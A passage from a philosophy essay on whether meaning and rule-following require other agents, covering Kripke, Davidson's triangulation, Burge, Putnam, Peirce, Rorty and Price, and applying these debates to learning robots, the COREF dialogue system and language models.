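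Wittgenstein's followers disagree about whether he would have accepted that such a Crusoe could follow a rule. Norman Malcolm thought that following a rule requires an actual community. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker thought that other people must be able to learn the rule, even if nobody ever does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on private language finds support for both views in Wittgenstein's texts and suggests that they may be compatible, just as chess is essentially a game for two but a person can play it alone, as long as solitary games aren't taken as the standard case.

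Under Malcolm's condition, an agent that had never communicated could not follow a rule. Baker and Hacker require only that someone could learn the agent's rules, and researchers can in principle learn the rules of any robot whose internal codes they can read. If rules only need to be shareable, a defender of Wittgenstein can accept much of the individual view.

Kripke replies that we may say Crusoe follows rules, but that in doing so we are "taking him into our community" and applying our tests to him. On this account, Crusoe can follow a rule while physically alone, but nobody follows one "considered in isolation". Blackburn answers with an example from Michael Dummett, in which a Rubik's cube washes up on the island and Crusoe learns to solve it on demand, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn. We use our own concepts to describe him, but we also use them to describe a tree on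 an uninhabited island, and the tree would be there whatever we thought. Kripke needs a reason to treat Crusoe's technique differently from the tree, beyond the fact that we are the ones describing it.

### Communities run out of examples too

Blackburn's main objection is that the sceptic's argument against one person works equally well against a whole community. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so some pairs of numbers are so large that nobody has ever added them. We can define a function that gives 5 for one such pair and matches addition everywhere else. Everything the community has done fits that function as well as it fits addition.

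He compares the members of a community to one person at different times. The sceptic asked what makes the woman's "plus" today mean the same as her "plus" yesterday. One can also ask what makes Jones's "plus" mean the same as Smith's, since their agreement so far might be luck. The community may answer that its members simply regard one another as meaning the same thing, but then the woman may say that she regards her earlier self in the same way. Wright (1984) also accepts that the community in the end does no better at securing objective meaning than the would-be private linguist.

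Kripke agrees that the community cannot find the missing fact either, and he relies instead on the conditions that license people to say what someone means. Boghossian objects that Kripke only describes when people do in fact say that someone means addition. Such a description could at most show that our language is not solitary, but Kripke needed to show that a solitary language is impossible.

Boghossian also doubts that Kripke's description of the practice is accurate. If Smith knew that he himself had been drinking, he would not hold their disagreement against Jones. Smith's agreement counts only when Smith is adding reliably, so what matters is whether Jones gave the sum. The condition people really use, then, is that Jones has given the sum in most cases so far, and it mentions nobody but Jones. Boghossian and Kripke both use the word "sum" without justifying it, because both have to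 describe the practice in ordinary language. A critic might object to this in Boghossian, but Kripke never doubted that numbers have sums.

A community may still help without solving the problem. In the comments on a blog post by Richard (2007), a philosopher who is apparently Philip Pettit granted that agreement leaves the rule indeterminate, but said that it gives each speaker a target that she can miss. The reply was that a person's own idealised dispositions also do this, because what she would say after careful thought can differ from what she says now. That reply seems right about having a target. Other people have the practical advantage that they can point out a miss. This supports the causal claim that they help speakers keep to a rule, but not the constitutive claim that following a rule depends on them.

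These objections remove Kripke's reason for preferring communities to individuals. They do not affect Davidson's separate argument for a second agent, and an individualist still has to explain what makes the woman's word mean plus.

### What she would have said

The most common individualist answer is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. If someone had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. Kripke raises three objections to this answer.

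Some numbers are too large for a person's brain to add, so she is not disposed to give their sum. Blackburn replies that a fragile glass would break against a rock on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. In the same way, she has steps for adding that somebody could in principle repeat any number of times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following, Boghossian later objected that the glass on Alpha Centauri is still the same glass, whereas a person who could add numbers of any size might need a brain as big as the universe. With that brain she would also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but we would not conclude that she has the ability to beat him now.

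People are also disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, she will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions to answer determine what she means, then she means some odd function for which 28 is the correct value, and she has made no error. Blackburn suggests looking at her other dispositions, especially which answers she would withdraw after checking. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the speaker is sober and rested. The encyclopedia's entry objects that a clear-headed speaker who gives the sum might still mean some other function and be calculating it incorrectly. To exclude that possibility, the theory would have to add that she means addition, which is what it is supposed to explain.

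Kripke's last objection is that a disposition concerns what she will answer, whereas meaning concerns what she should answer. Blackburn agrees, and thinks dispositions can determine which function she means but cannot explain what it is to be faithful to it. Other philosophers deny that meaning in itself implies anything about what she should answer. Some, including Boghossian in the case of thoughts, suspect that meaning something is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. Kripke thought this view was desperate. It would allow a solitary agent to mean something, but it gives no way to tell which solitary agents do.

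### An agent that corrects itself

Suppose one firm builds a calculator to add, but a wiring fault makes it give some wrong sums, while another firm deliberately builds a machine that gives the same answers. The two machines may be physically identical, but only the first is malfunctioning, because its answers differ from what its makers wanted.

An agent that learns from consequences has an advantage over the calculator because it changes its answers when events don't match them. Blackburn thought this kind of further disposition might select a rule. For example, if Smith uses addition to predict counts, and she puts 19 apples with 19 others and counts 38, she has a reason to give up her answer of 28 even if nobody else corrects her.

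Her experience still fits many rules. Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, illustrate this with the series 2, 4, 8. Doubling continues it with 16, and adding 2 and 4 by turns continues it with 10. They also give a cubic formula that produces 2, 4, 8 and then 7004. Their own program continues a series of datasets by summarising each one in statistics, such as its size and how strongly it clusters, and extending the trend in those statistics while staying close to their past average. The method is practical, but the program reaches an answer because its designers decided which statistics matter and how to extend them, and Kripke's sceptic asks about that very choice.

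The robot arm that sorted the ring with the cubes was in the same position, because all its pushes were the same length. Its category might be "things that do not roll freely when pushed" or "things that do not roll freely when pushed 20 centimetres", and all its data fit both. If a longer push set one of these objects rolling, a prediction that it would stay put would be wrong, but that would not settle whether the category was mistaken or had only ever covered short pushes. The trained network determines what the robot will predict for a long push, but Kripke's question is what it should predict to keep to the same category.

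The individualist can reasonably say that the robot does not need an answer, because it can revise its category and predict better next time, whichever rule it was following before. That gives the robot a standard for its predictions, but it does not settle whether its earlier use of the category was correct. Someone who takes the social view cannot settle that merely by adding more robots, since their joint experience would also be finite.

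### Language models and the rule of addition

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies Wittgenstein and Kripke to large language models. He argues that a model may produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. In his view, when a person talks with a model, only the person enforces correctness and bears responsibility, and the model's output counts only if people take it up. He says the same of conventions that models form among themselves.

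He holds that this is true however capable the model becomes, and that no test of its behaviour could show otherwise, because the question is about the model's position in a practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position. Fenoglio also reports that O'Connor, another philosopher writing on Wittgenstein and language models, concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model takes part in a language game. This is Wittgenstein's term for an activity in which words have their use.

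Fenoglio gets less support from Kripke than he supposes. He takes from Kripke the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines how it should continue, and infers that shared practice must determine it. Blackburn's objection applies to this inference because shared practice is also finite, and Fenoglio's use of Kripke does not answer it.

Many models would also seem to pass Kripke's own test. They agree with us about most sums, and if their errors look like errors in adding, we may say that they mean addition, just as Smith may say it of Jones. Fenoglio excludes them with a stronger requirement, taken from Robert Brandom, that a speaker must be able to undertake commitments, answer challenges and lose standing when the answers are bad. This reasonably explains why people, and not chatbots, should be held responsible for a wrong figure in a tax return. To show that a model cannot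 follow a rule, Fenoglio would also have to show that following a rule requires that kind of accountability, and the example of Crusoe with his cube gives good reason to doubt that it does.

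## Davidson's argument that objectivity takes two agents

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also thought that an agent needs others, but his argument does not depend on rules or on what a community would say. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, a collection of his essays, Davidson (2001) holds that each speaker needs another creature that responds both to the speaker and to the same objects. He called this triangulation, after the method of working out how far away something is by sighting it from two places. He doubted that speakers need to share a language. If the only two speakers in the world spoke Sherpa and English, he thought, they could still understand each other.

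Davidson gives two arguments that objectivity takes two agents. One, mainly in "The Second Person" (1992) and "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), concerns what a thought is about. The other, in "Rational Animals" (1982), concerns what a creature needs to have beliefs. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, examines them separately and finds a different gap in each.

### The child and the table

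A child babbles, and an adult rewards it when it happens to make a sound like "table" near a table. Before long the child says "table" whenever it sees one. Davidson asks what makes the table the thing the child is responding to, when the table is only one of many causes of the word. The chain of causes runs back from the word through nerve signals and light at the retina to the table, then to the carpenter who made it, and eventually to the Big Bang. The pattern of light at the eye is in one way a better candidate than the table, because it produces the word every time, whereas the table produces it only in good conditions.

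Watching the child for longer does not show whether it is responding to tables or to the patterns of light that they send to its eyes. Whenever the child treats two tables as alike, it also treats those patterns as alike, so its behaviour fits both descriptions, however complicated it becomes.

The adult is supposed to settle which cause the child is responding to. Like the child, the adult finds tables alike, and the adult also finds the child's utterances of "table" alike. We can then draw one line from the child to the table, another from the adult to the table, and a third between them. Light entering one person's eye has no effect on the other person, but the two causal chains meet at the table, so Davidson takes the table to be what the child is responding to.

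Davidson thinks that with only one creature, there is no answer to find, so the problem is not about how an observer could find out. He also says that the triangle is not enough to give the child the concept of a table. The child and the adult must also each be aware that the other is responding to the same thing, which he thinks requires communication.

### Two people watching the news

Ludwig objects that when two causal chains share one cause, they usually share earlier causes too. Suppose two people watching the television news cry out at the same moment. The screen caused both cries, but so did the signal that reached the set, the events in the studio and the event being reported. Similarly, the carpenter who made the table is a common cause of what the child and the adult say about it. A second creature may rule out causes inside each creature's eyes, but not these earlier shared causes.

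Davidson could answer that only the nearest common cause counts. For the two viewers, that would be the screen, although they may well be exclaiming about an election. He could add that he meant the rule only for the simplest words, which children learn with the objects in front of them.

Even then, the rule may not exclude stimulation at the eye. *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* (Montminy, 2003) describes a solitary Robinson Crusoe, like Ayer's, who says "banana" when he sees one. We could take his word to refer to bananas or to sensory stimulations that come from bananas. Montminy defines these stimulations so broadly that there is one wherever there is a banana. If we also take "ripe" to mean "coming from a ripe thing", and adjust Robinson's other words to match, then every sentence he utters is true in the same circumstances as before. Friday's arrival doesn't change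 this, because if Robinson says that he and Friday are responding to a common cause, we can reinterpret "common cause" too.

Montminy does not conclude that Robinson has no thoughts. Davidson accepted that nothing settles whether a person's word refers to whole bananas or to undetached banana parts, and he did not think this prevented anyone from having thoughts. Montminy sees no reason why it should be more serious if nothing settles whether Robinson is thinking about the banana or about the stimulations it causes.

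In practice, we choose the table because tables are what we notice. Davidson says this too, and attributes it partly to evolution. But Ludwig points out that if we choose by our own sense of what is similar, the causal facts about the two creatures are not enough. We are also assuming that the other creature finds the same things similar. This assumption is safe for a human child, but less safe for an animal that senses magnetic fields or, presumably, for a robot.

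Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends Davidson by conceding part of his argument. She distinguishes the distance problem, how far along the causal chain the relevant cause lies, from the aspect problem, which feature of that cause matters. The child might be responding to the table, its colour, its shape or its surface. Verheggen thinks the distance problem is not real, and that we can correctly describe even a solitary creature as reacting to things around it.

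The aspect problem is harder. Davidson thought that when two lionesses hunt a gazelle while watching both it and each other, their interaction is enough to make the gazelle what they respond to. But their interaction does not determine whether they respond to it as a gazelle, as food or as something that runs. Verheggen argues that only the creatures themselves can settle this, by distinguishing what is the same from what merely seems the same to them. To do that, they need a concept of objectivity, which she thinks they can get only by talking to each other. If she is right, the argument about the table depends on the argument about belief.

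### A coin that isn't there

Davidson's argument begins with an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. Malcolm said that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asked whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He found it hard to make sense of the question. To have a belief about a tree, he argued, a creature needs many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn. He admitted that this shows at most that there cannot be much thought without language.

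His main argument has three steps.

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief.
2. A belief is something that can be true or false, whatever the believer thinks, so anyone with the concept of a belief also has the concept of objective truth.
3. Only communication can give a creature the concept of objective truth.

He supports the first step with an example. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. He is surprised, not just startled, because he realises his belief was false. That realisation is a belief about a belief. Davidson claims that any creature with beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

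Montminy replies that "surprise" is ambiguous. If it only means being startled and changing one's mind, then every believer can plausibly be surprised, but this doesn't require beliefs about one's beliefs. If it includes the thought "I was wrong", it does require such beliefs, but then it is not obvious that every believer is capable of it. Montminy suggests the weaker requirement that a believer tend to adjust its beliefs in the right way when it meets new evidence. A solitary animal could do this.

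The third step needs a second agent. Davidson argues that communication is enough to give a creature the concept of truth, because people who understand each other must think of a world they share, even when they disagree about it. He also needs to show that nothing else is enough, but admits, "I confess I do not know how to show this." Instead, he offers the analogy of a man bolted to the ground, who could see the direction of distant objects but would need a second viewpoint for the question of how far away they were to mean anything to him. Davidson thinks another speaker provides that viewpoint in the case of truth.

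The analogy also suggests a way to do without a second agent, since a man who is not bolted down can get a second viewpoint by walking. Ludwig describes a walker who sees a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, the walker sees only a small withered tree. Men do not turn into trees, so he has to give up a belief, most obviously the earlier one. Ludwig concludes that one thinker at two times can supply the contrast between how things seem and how they are. Montminy's Robinson has a similar experience when a stone he throws bounces off a frozen pond, after every stone he threw there before had sunk.

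### The empty blackberry bush

In a 2016 book written with Robert Myers, Verheggen considers a similar case, in which a woman who has always been alone regularly finds blackberries on a certain bush, until one day there are none. She may decide that the bush is bare, or that she took a wrong turn and this is a different bush. Verheggen argues that whichever she decides will be right according to her, so she has no objective way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If two people are picking together, and one says it is the same bush while the other says they took a wrong turn, neither can settle the question alone, so they have to distinguish being right from seeming right.

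*Triangulation* (2021), a philosophy blog essay, argues that the solitary woman can be wrong about a bush without a second person. In its example, she has a map with the distances between the trees marked in paces. If she took a wrong turn, she can predict from the map that she will find her usual bush somewhere else. She can also look on the ground for pips or signs of birds. This evidence isn't conclusive, but neither is evidence in science, and nobody infers that scientists cannot be wrong. She may decide that it is a different bush and later find reasons to think she was mistaken. *Triangulation* asks what a second picker adds, since two people who disagree about a bush would presumably look at the same map and ground.

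Verheggen replies that the defence assumes what is in question, because a woman who can compare theories about a bush already has beliefs and understands that they can conflict. *Triangulation* answers that Davidson's defenders make the same assumption about the pair. If a solitary creature's responses are only noises and movements, a second creature just adds more of them. Verheggen accepts that her account is circular in this sense. She says only that thinkers must have communicated, and does not claim to explain how creatures without thoughts come to have them. But that makes it harder to see why she can assume thought in a pair of creatures and not in a solitary one.

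Her strongest point is about meaning. She says two speakers settle together what would make a word correct, but do not then decide whether a particular case meets that condition. The solitary woman can use the map to find out where she is, but not what she meant by "the same bush". But this is close to Kripke's question, which is no easier to answer for two speakers than for one.

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, gave a different reason why the concept of objectivity requires someone else. O'Madagain reconstructs it in *Davidson and Husserl on the Social Origin of Our Concept of Objectivity* with the example of an apple. I see the front and expect to see the back if I walk round. I could still think that the world consists only of my experiences, because the back may be just an experience I would have later. But if you are standing on the other side, you are now having an experience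 of the apple that is not mine and does not depend on me. Once I recognise that, I cannot consistently believe that the apple is only my experience of it.

The second agent therefore contributes something that my own past cannot. It is less clear why the other person has to be real, since I could imagine how the apple would look now if I were standing over there. O'Madagain answers that imagining this already requires the concept of objectivity. If so, Husserl has explained one way to acquire the concept, but the walker on the hillside may still acquire it in another way.

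### Before and after Friday

Even if Davidson is right that thought has something to do with a second agent, it does not follow that a thinker must have met one. Montminy imagines Robinson looking at a banana and saying "banana" just before he first meets Friday, then doing exactly the same after they have met. Davidson has to hold that only the later word is about a banana, even though he does not claim that meeting Friday changed how Robinson sees bananas. Montminy argues that Davidson's reasons support at most the weaker claim that a thinker must be capable of triangulating. Similarly, one might say that a surface is red if normal observers would judge it red, without requiring that anyone has looked at it.

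Davidson believed that thought depends on history. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy would talk as he did, but Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, because nothing in the world had caused it to learn its words. Even if we accept this, Robinson has been seeing and eating bananas for years, and that history could explain why his word is about bananas. Davidson still needs a reason why Robinson must also have a history with Friday.

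The weaker claim is much easier for an individualist to accept. An agent that had learned everything alone could satisfy it, as long as it could interact with another agent if one appeared.

### Burge and the size of a door

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge rejects a requirement behind both of Davidson's arguments. He argues that a creature can perceive objective things without an idea of objectivity. His main evidence is perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a feature of an object as the same when the stimulation it produces changes.

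Size is the standard example. The angle that a distant object takes up in the visual field is roughly its height divided by its distance. A door two metres high takes up about 0.2 radians from ten metres away and about 0.1 from twenty. If an animal's visual state followed only the image, it would halve. But a visual system that also has information about distance can in effect multiply the two, and get two metres both times:

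0.2 × 10 = 0.1 × 20 = 2

The perceptual state then varies with the door's size, not just with the light on the retina. Burge argues that this distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation, and that it happens within individual animals, many of which have no language. What an animal needs to do also helps determine what it perceives, because it eats, chases and flees from objects around it, not patterns of light.

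Davidson had discussed Burge's earlier work in a 1990 essay. They agreed that a thought's normal causes help to determine what it is about, but disagreed about what determines which cause is the normal one. Burge had remarked that descriptions in terms of light at the retina would be very complicated. Davidson replied that they would be complicated for us, because we find it natural to group cows together but not the patterns of light that come from cows. Perceptual constancy gives Burge a better answer than complexity, because the animal's own visual system groups very different patterns of light together, regardless of who is watching.

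Montminy, writing before Burge's book, considered and rejected an argument from constancy. He argued that we can always put every pattern of stimulation that makes Robinson say "banana" into a single class, including the near and far views, the smell and the taste, and that Robinson's response then follows that class. This is true, but it does not help Davidson, because Montminy uses the same kind of redescription against the example of the child and the adult. If we allow it, adding a second creature does not fix what a word is about either, and if we rule it out as artificial, constancy may be enough to fix this with only one creature.

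O'Madagain raises a different objection, that size constancy also occurs in dreams. A tree in a dream can seem to stay the same size as the dreamer approaches it, so a person could have such experiences and think that the tree and its changing appearance were both products of the mind. This is a good reason to deny that constancy amounts to understanding objectivity, but Burge claims only that an animal can be right or wrong about the size of a door without understanding that it can be wrong. Davidson has to show that this is impossible, at least for beliefs, and he tried to do so with the argument about surprise.

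### Whose mistake is a prediction error?

Davidson considered the philosopher Donald Weiss's example of an intelligent creature with no company. Arthur is a sort of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth. He heats a piece of metal and finds that he cannot hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson thought Weiss's description assumed what it was meant to show, but he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. So we need to ask what surprise would be in an agent that learns alone.

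When Sutton's robot wrongly predicted a touch, it used the error to learn, so the error was more than something an observer noticed. But the robot did not represent its earlier prediction as false. It replaced one number with another, which is closer to being startled than to being surprised. Its designers defined the prediction as being about the bumper signal, so it is clear which link in the causal chain the prediction concerned. If someone says that the robot has learned about walls, that is unclear again.

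To meet Davidson's condition, a lone agent would have to keep track of its predictions, treat each prediction and its result as being about the same thing, and distinguish its own mistakes from changes in the world. Robots that make maps as they move do part of this. They work out their position from the same readings they use to draw the map. If such a robot predicts a doorway but detects a wall, the map may be wrong or the robot may be somewhere else, much as the woman may be at the wrong bush. The robot can compare how well each explanation fits its other readings, and some of these systems can later reverse an earlier conclusion that they had returned to a familiar place.

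Davidson would probably have denied that a mapping robot has beliefs, because it knows so little about doors and walls. This objection is about how much the robot knows, so a single robot that knew far more might meet it, but adding a second robot that knew equally little would not help.

Burge's account allows another answer, which is that a mistake can be an agent's own even if the agent does not recognise it as one. An animal that misjudges a gap and falls has made a mistake, even if it has no concept of a mistake. This answer works best for animals, because their perception serves their own needs. For a machine, we would still have to determine whether the purpose it failed to serve was its own or its designer's.

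### Davidson on thinking machines

Davidson applied his views to computers in two essays from 1990, reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004). He had no objection in principle to a thinking machine, whether it was made of silicon or "reconstituted orange juice". But he rejected Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and has to tell it apart from a person. Good answers would show that somebody knew English and knew about the world, but not that the machine did, because a programmer could have supplied the connections between words and things and left the machine to handle only the words.

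Davidson therefore wanted the interrogator to be able to watch the machine respond to objects that both of them could perceive. Even this might not be enough, because a computer with a camera and a suitable program could say "That's a dog" at the right moments without ever having learned anything from dogs. Davidson thought that it would not mean dog by "dog", and that there would be no reason to think it meant anything. He admitted that he could not say exactly what kind of history a machine would need.

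By this standard, a language model that has learned only from text is like Turing's hidden machine, since the people who wrote the text connected the words to things. A robot that learns by pushing objects around comes closer to meeting the standard, because its categories come from its own dealings with those objects. Davidson also sets less strict conditions for machines than for Robinson. He says a machine must have learned from causal interactions with the world, and a human interpreter must be able to understand its thinking. A machine could meet both conditions before anyone had spoken to it.

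## Whether truth and meaning belong to a community

Davidson required only one other creature, but other philosophers give a role to a whole community of speakers. Some hold that a community helps determine what words mean, and some hold that truth is a matter of what a community accepts or would accept. These claims are different, because English speakers could agree on what "poisonous" means without thereby deciding which mushrooms are poisonous.

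### Elms, beeches and arthritis

The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) he admitted that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, so he would have been wrong to call a beech an elm. To show that nothing in his own mind explained this, he imagined a planet just like Earth except that its people use "elm" for beeches and "beech" for elms. His exact double there would have the same thoughts in his head but would mean beech by "elm".

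Putnam's explanation is that he relied on speakers who could tell the trees apart. He called this the division of linguistic labour. People who wear gold rings care whether the gold is real, but they do not need to know how to test it, as long as somebody does. He proposed that every language has some words of this kind, though he thought "chair" was not one of them. He left it to sociolinguists to test the proposal.

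In 1979 Tyler Burge, whose later account of perception doesn't require a second creature, extended the point from words to thoughts. His example is a patient, called Bert in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, who has many true beliefs about arthritis but also the false belief that he has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, Bert then gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

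Burge then supposes that Bert's body and experiences are the same, but that the people around him use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community, Bert would have said something true, and he would have been thinking about this wider range of ailments, not about arthritis. Only the community's use of the word has changed, so Burge concludes that this use helps to determine what Bert thinks.

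The example depends on Bert's willingness to defer. He thinks the doctor is correcting his opinion about his leg, not describing a local custom. A more stubborn patient could answer that he uses the word differently, and then the doctor's definition would not show that he was wrong. Michael McKinsey denies that the example shows that every belief's content depends on the believer's community, and he thinks what it does show is no serious problem for individualism about the mind. The example also allows that a patient living alone could notice that his thigh hurts as his knees do, try the same remedy on both, and find that he was wrong to expect it to work.

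Putnam's best-known example also implies that a whole community can be wrong about what its own word applies to. He imagines a planet whose lakes contain a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula. In 1750 nobody on Earth could have told the two apart, so English speakers might well have called a glass of XYZ "water". Putnam holds that they would all have been mistaken, because they used "water" for the liquid in their own lakes and for whatever was the same liquid. XYZ was a different liquid, although no expert would find this out for another fifty years.

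### A machine that calls a rectangle a square

DeVault, Oved and Stone, in *Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (2006), applied Putnam's idea to COREF, a program that describes one of several shapes on a screen until the user can pick it out. COREF classifies an object x as a square when

rectangle(x) and length(x) / width(x) ≤ 1 + ε

Here ε is a small tolerance, which any system that measures lengths needs because measurements are noisy. If ε were 0.1, a rectangle 108 millimetres long and 100 wide would count as a square. In the conversation that DeVault and colleagues analyse, COREF calls such a rectangle a square. The user asks whether it means a rectangle, then asks which square it means, and finally says there is no square. COREF cannot interpret that last remark, so it ignores it and adds that the square is solid.

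DeVault and colleagues think that COREF does not mean square by "square" because it lacks what they call societal grounding. They rule out a poor definition or inaccurate sorting of shapes as the reason, because Putnam had both problems with elms and still meant elm by "elm". They also rule out a lack of experience, because someone who has never seen an elm can sensibly ask "Is that an elm?" An agent has societally grounded an internal symbol in a meaning, such as the property of being square, if and only if it meets two conditions.

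1. The symbol has that meaning because of its origin. Either the agent connected the symbol to squares it had perceived, or it heard another member of the community use a word to mean square, and it uses the symbol for whatever that speaker meant.
2. The agent is committed to the symbol. It uses the symbol to interpret what others say and what it perceives, and it tries to reconcile its own beliefs and classifier with credible statements and new perceptions.

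COREF shows no such commitment when it ignores "there is no square". DeVault and colleagues describe, but had not built, an improved version that would ask "isn't the solid one a square?", accept the answer "no", and adjust ε. They conclude that connecting words to sensors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to mean something by those words. A system that kept its use of words in line with its community's could mean what it said even if it had perceived little and classified things badly.

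This weakens the individual view less than it seems to. Speakers can borrow a meaning from one another, but the chain has to end with someone who has perceived the thing, so the community as a whole still needs experience. DeVault and colleagues are also defining what it takes to mean something by a word, which they say requires more than having an internal symbol with a meaning. By their account, a robot that had always been alone could have a symbol for squares but no word for them.

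DeVault and colleagues also criticize Steels's experiments with colour words. The agents adjust their words after every failed round, but they ignore the important difference between a correct statement that was misunderstood and a wrong one that was understood. DeVault and colleagues suspect that COREF was understood but wrong. If that is possible, speakers can communicate perfectly well and still say something false.

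### Words borrowed by a language model

If Putnam could borrow "elm" from people who knew about elms, perhaps a language model can borrow it from the people who wrote its training text. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) attributes this view to Mandelkern and Linzen, among others. A man is called James because his parents gave him that name and other people picked it up, not because he fits a description of a James. In the same way, a model's word "elm" would refer to elms because it comes at the end of a chain of uses that began with people looking at elms.

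Patrick Butlin restricts the idea to chatbots, because they learn from what people tell them in conversation. One of his requirements is that they defer to experts. If a chatbot learns that experts do not count a certain tree as an elm, it must be disposed to stop counting it as one.

Søgaard objects that a company might try to train a language model into a chatbot and find that no changes were needed. The model and the chatbot would then have identical parameters, yet only the chatbot would understand language, which he calls absurd. But Putnam and his double were identical too, and Davidson's swamp copy was supposed to have no thoughts at all. Philosophers who accept those examples already believe that history can make such a difference, and Søgaard does not show that they are wrong.

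His objection to relying on the chain alone is better. Suppose a model learned nothing from its training text except that capital letters often follow full stops. It would be at the end of the same chain as any other model, so its "elm" would refer to elms too. DeVault and colleagues can exclude this model with their second condition, because the model does nothing to keep its use of "elm" consistent with anyone else's.

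Søgaard himself thinks a model's words refer partly through the chain and partly through the structure of what the model has learned. As evidence for the role of structure, he cites work in which researchers matched words in two languages without a dictionary, by comparing how separately trained models arranged them. He argues that this would not have worked if the models had learned only which words go together. He calls reference through structure weak reference, because it connects a model to other representations of the world and not to the world itself. He thinks structure is better suited to colour words, and chains to proper names.

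It is harder to say whether language models have the commitment that COREF lacked. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from taking part in it. A system conforms if its output matches the way people talk. To take part, it must be able to give the norm as its reason, respond to challenges and dispute the norm itself. Schlangen thought the language systems of 2022 only conformed. His example was a version of GPT-3 that could not identify which of two objects in front of the screen was green, and instead repeated its general remarks about the colour.

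Chatbots can now look at pictures, explain their choice of words and change an answer when a user objects, which makes that example much less convincing. But a correction during a conversation does not change the model's parameters. Unless the system stores the correction somewhere, it will repeat the mistake with the next user, and so fall short of what DeVault and colleagues require of a speaker.

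Even if a model's words refer to things through the people who wrote its training text, that determines only what its sentences are about, not whether they are true. A model that repeats a misprint from the field guides says something false about a real mushroom, which it could not do if its words referred to nothing.

### Peirce and Rorty on truth

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce connected truth itself with a community of investigators. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he observed that scientists who measured the speed of light in very different ways might get different results at first, but the results would move closer together as they improved their methods. He defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is bound to agree on in the end, and reality as what that opinion represents. This community has no fixed membership and its investigation has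 no set end, so no actual group can represent it.

Richard Rorty kept the role of the community but dropped the idea of an end of inquiry. According to *Pragmatism, Truth, and Naturalism* (Knowles, 2026), Rorty argued that we can only try to find out what is true by justifying our beliefs, and that only other beliefs can justify them. Aiming at truth as well would not change what we do, so he thought pragmatists should stop treating truth as a separate goal. In his view, the world can cause us to believe things, but we justify our beliefs to one another.

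Rorty accepted that a justified belief may turn out not to be true, so he did not think that "true" means "justified". But he took this possibility as a reminder that we might change our minds when we meet a future audience. Otherwise, he thought we call a statement true as a sort of compliment, because we agree with it.

### Price's friction

The Australian philosopher Huw Price answered Rorty in "Truth as Convenient Friction" (2003). He accepted that a norm has to affect what people do, and argued that truth makes a very large difference. To show this, he imagined a community of "merely opinionated asserters", or Mo'ans. They criticise a speaker for saying what she doesn't believe, or for believing something she has good reason to reject. They have no other norm for assertions.

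Price calls truth a third norm, besides sincerity and justification, and describes it as "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another". The Mo'ans are speakers who lack this norm. Suppose one Mo'an says that red mushrooms are safe and another says that they are poisonous, and both are sincere and have good reasons. Neither finds any fault with the other. We would think that one of them must be mistaken, which would give us a reason to argue and look for more evidence. We suspend the norm when we compare our favourite ice creams, since two people can differ without either being at fault.

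Rorty replied that people pursue a disagreement when they need to cooperate. He said they would argue about ice cream too if manufacturers made only one flavour. Price pointed out that people also argue when no cooperation depends on it, as in philosophy. Rorty then doubted that the Mo'ans were possible, because creatures that never tried to correct one another would not be making assertions. Price was happy to agree, since this made the third norm even more important than he had said. Knowles thinks that Price gives a better description of what people do than Rorty did, and that Rorty would have had to persuade people to give up many of their arguments.

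In *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, Price (2026) uses the third norm to fill a gap in Davidson's triangle. Davidson thought that two creatures reacting to the same thing could have the idea of a mistake, but that we probably could not explain how they came to have it. Price suggests that our ancestors already praised and blamed each other for other things, and began to do so for agreeing and disagreeing. He offers this as an account of what the concept of truth is for, not as a definition.

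Two of Sutton's robots that made different predictions about the same event would be rather like Mo'ans. Each would correct itself when the outcome arrived, but neither would treat the other's prediction as a reason to check its own, though doing so would be useful. One prediction would still be further from the outcome than the other, whether or not either robot criticised the other.

### When everyone is wrong

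Suppose everyone in a village agrees that the mushroom with the slow toxin is safe. The people who eat it will still fall ill in ten years. If their agreement made it true that the mushroom was safe, there would be nothing to discover, and a villager who suspected the mushroom would be wrong until she persuaded the others. It would also be hard to see what evidence she could use, since liver damage in the people who ate it would be irrelevant. None of the three philosophers thought that agreement at a given time makes a statement true, but their views have different implications for the village.

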